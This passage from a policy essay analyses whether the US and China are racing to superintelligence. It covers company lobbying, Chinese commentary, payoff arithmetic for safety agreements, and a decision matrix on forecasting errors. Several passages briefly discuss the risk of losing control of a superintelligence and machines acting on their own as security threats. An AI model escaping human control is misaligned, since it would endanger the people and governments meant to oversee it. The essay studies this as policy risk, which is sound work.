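Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strong against the claim that the US and Chinese governments are racing to superintelligence, but much weaker against the claim that the two countries are racing in the ordinary sense of competing for the lead in AI. China has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the two countries plainly compete over chips and customers. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that for most of the time people have talked about an AI race, they haven't necessarily meant one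 for total world domination.

Even careful writers blur the race in the Action Plan with a race to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites the Plan's title and its call to win "this race" alongside people who do want to reach AGI first, though the Plan never describes the race as one to AGI. The paper nevertheless concludes that no race to AGI is under way yet. Rendall and colleagues add that the sale of H200 chips suggests Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

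The record therefore supports the claim that Washington has chosen to compete in AI and let American companies move fast, but not that it has chosen to race to superintelligence. If it never made that decision, it also never weighed the case against it. The effect may still be much the same, because some of the companies that benefit from faster permits and lighter rules intend to build superintelligence.

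### Can companies cite the race to justify their own speed?

Companies and their investors have cited China to argue against regulation for years. In 2024, when California considered making developers test powerful models for safety, a campaign site funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission for the Action Plan, by Transformer's count. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that arms-race language has led Washington to sacrifice domestic regulation.

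A company's claim that it must hurry towards superintelligence for the sake of the country holds only if the government wants the country to get there first, a rival is close enough to win, and the company's own speed adds to the national lead. The policy texts don't support the first condition. The second is disputed because Chinese developers have far less money and compute. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

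The third is doubtful even if the other two are true. Suppose two American companies are both nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and one of them spends three extra months on safety tests. That company falls behind its American competitor, but the American lead is still nine months because the competitor still has it. The lead over China shrinks only if both companies slow down, so rivalry with China matters to the debate over industry-wide rules but gives a single company little reason to rush.

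A company can reasonably cite official policy to justify moving quickly in ordinary commercial work, because the Plan encourages it to build data centers, export its products and use AI. Companies should be more careful about treating official talk of a race as independent confirmation that one exists, because some of that talk began with them.

### How Beijing might read American policy

Samm Sacks, who researches Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the Action Plan came out. The Plan's opening line describes a race for global dominance but does not mention superintelligence. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told a meeting in Shanghai that the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

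Chinese commentators disagree about the Manhattan Project comparison. *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (Xin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), written for a research center at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the Genesis Mission as a nationwide mobilization on the scale of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, judging by its policy intensity and size. Zhang (2025) reads the text of the order more closely and rejects the comparison in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, published in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. He argues that the wartime government owned its project and controlled the patents, whereas Washington now stands in line "like any other customer" for technology it doesn't own.

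The mission's small budget and long timetable support Zhang's reading, but a military planner in Beijing may not want to rely on it. China would waste some money if it treated Genesis as a crash program and it was only a science program, but it could lose badly if it made the opposite mistake. Officials whose job is to expect the worst will therefore tend to take a Manhattan Project comparison more seriously than the person who made it did.

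Reactions to "Super Intelligence" have been calmer so far. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. A foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of term and that the two sides could seek consensus as the technology developed (also reported in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)).

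Analysts said more. Liu Dian of Fudan University told China's state broadcaster that the change of name did not mean a real change in American strategy. He thought it was meant to rally investors and the public politically behind larger spending, and to give Washington more say in how the world defines the technology. Jiang Yuhao dismissed the name altogether. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he wrote that it did nothing about AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology sector, or about models' trouble with skills people can't put into words.

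Both men correctly saw that the label was not a forecast, but translation could still mislead Chinese readers. In English, a careful writer can distinguish the official "Super Intelligence" from superintelligence with a space and two capital letters. Chinese has no capital letters or spaces between words, and the same four characters serve for both terms. If an American official says that the United States intends to dominate Super Intelligence, a Chinese reader has to work out from the context whether he means chatbots or a machine that could overpower China.

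Many Chinese writers also think of the contest in ordinary terms. Di argues in *China's AI Strategy* that supremacy in AI will depend on processing the data of billions of people and attracting talent. A reader who shares that view will probably see the Action Plan as a bid for markets, which it mostly is. But Rendall and colleagues warn that although China doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence now, it may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold.

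### Does a race for markets leave more room for agreement?

It generally does, because either side can punish cheating. Suppose two governments agree to make their companies test new models before release, and the deal is worth 10 a year to each (the numbers are invented). If one government secretly drops the tests, its companies win customers and it gets 14 that year. The other then finds out and drops its tests too, and from then on each gets only 6 a year.

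| | Total after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the deal | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Cheats in the first year | 14 | 20 | 26 |

Under the market deal, a government that cheats is worse off by the third year, so one that looks a few years ahead keeps its word. In a race for a decisive strategic advantage, however, a one-year head start may be enough to win for good. The victim could then never retaliate, so the threat of retaliation that enforces the market deal would be gone.

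Market competition can also obstruct agreement on safety, because countries may compete to set the safety standards. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Bessent has written that the "real threat to AI safety" is letting any other nation set the global standard. Someone who holds that view may reject a sensible Chinese proposal because it is Chinese.

The superintelligence premise can also make agreement *more* attractive, if leaders doubt that anyone could control the machine. Say that certain victory is worth 100 to a government, a lasting agreement is worth 60, and losing control of a superintelligence costs 1,000. If *q* is the chance of losing control after winning, victory is worth less than the agreement when

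100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q* < 60, so *q* > 40/1,100 ≈ 3.6 percent

On these numbers, a 4 percent risk is enough to make racing a bad choice even for a country that is guaranteed to win. This is roughly why Rendall and colleagues think both countries have a vital interest in avoiding the race. They accept that a treaty would be hard to verify, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. So they put more hope in joint safety research, which could help whoever builds it first.

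Unlike Rendall and colleagues, who rely on cooperation, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who had recently taken out a full-page advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". They expect that any country's bid for sole control of superintelligence would provoke rivals to sabotage it, and that fear of sabotage could restrain everyone. They also warn that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

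Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Deterrence of this kind also requires each side to know what would provoke the other, which is difficult when one side's official term for the prohibited system also covers software that recommends films.

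Researchers at RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the American government, have tried to plan without choosing a forecast. In a 2025 paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd identified five national-security problems that AGI could cause: sudden wonder weapons, gradual shifts in power between countries, amateurs able to make weapons of mass destruction, machines that act on their own, and general instability. Racing might help with the first and would probably aggravate the last two. The essays in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) differ on how worried to be. In one, cited by Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If he is right, rivals would gain less by winning the race and could more easily reach a deal.

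The agreements so far are the sort that commercial rivals can make. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, with another round of talks planned for November, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. These commit neither country to build less. Also in September, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China signed, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported.

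### Two ways to be wrong

Whether American policy should assume that superintelligence is near depends on both the forecast and the harm each possible mistake would do. The table lists the main downside in each case. In the table, "assumes" means that the government races on that assumption.

| | Policy assumes superintelligence soon | Policy does not assume it |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence comes soon** | Haste: someone loses control of the machine, or a rival goes to war to stop it | Unreadiness: companies build it before the government has the knowledge or legal powers to respond |
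| **It does not come soon** | Misdirection: money and talent go to the wrong contest, and a rival arms in response | Neglect: cheap preparations lapse, and the country is no readier if the forecast later comes true |

Eric Schmidt has written about both ways of being wrong. Five months after *Superintelligence Strategy*, he and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI. They wrote that nobody knew how soon it would come, and that China might meanwhile pull ahead by using existing AI throughout its economy. This is the loss shown in the lower left of the table. Their advice is sound if AGI is decades away, but if it is three years away, wide use of today's chatbots will not make up for having no plan. Schmidt could reply that his earlier paper addressed that danger.

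The lower left also has a downside abroad. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in an arms race, or who misjudge how close the race is, may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely.

A little algebra shows which of the costs matters most. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence comes soon. Call the cost of misdirection *a*, of unreadiness *b*, and of haste *c*, and count neglect as zero. Assuming superintelligence is then the better policy when *pc* + (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pb*, or

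*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

as long as *b* is greater than *c*. Suppose that misdirection costs 1, unreadiness 20 and haste 10. The government should race if it thinks superintelligence has more than a 9 percent chance of coming soon. If haste costs 18, the threshold rises to 33 percent. If haste costs as much as unreadiness, no forecast, however certain, justifies the race. People who agree completely about when superintelligence will arrive can therefore still disagree about racing, as Aschenbrenner and Rendall would.

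Preparing for superintelligence without racing towards it is much easier to justify. If preparation costs 0.1 and halves the damage from unreadiness, from 20 to 10, it is worthwhile at any probability above about 1 percent. American policy is mostly in the right-hand column of the table, but it includes a few preparations of this kind, such as the voluntary model tests and the Pentagon's committee on AGI. The committee, however, has so few resources that it is unlikely to halve the damage.
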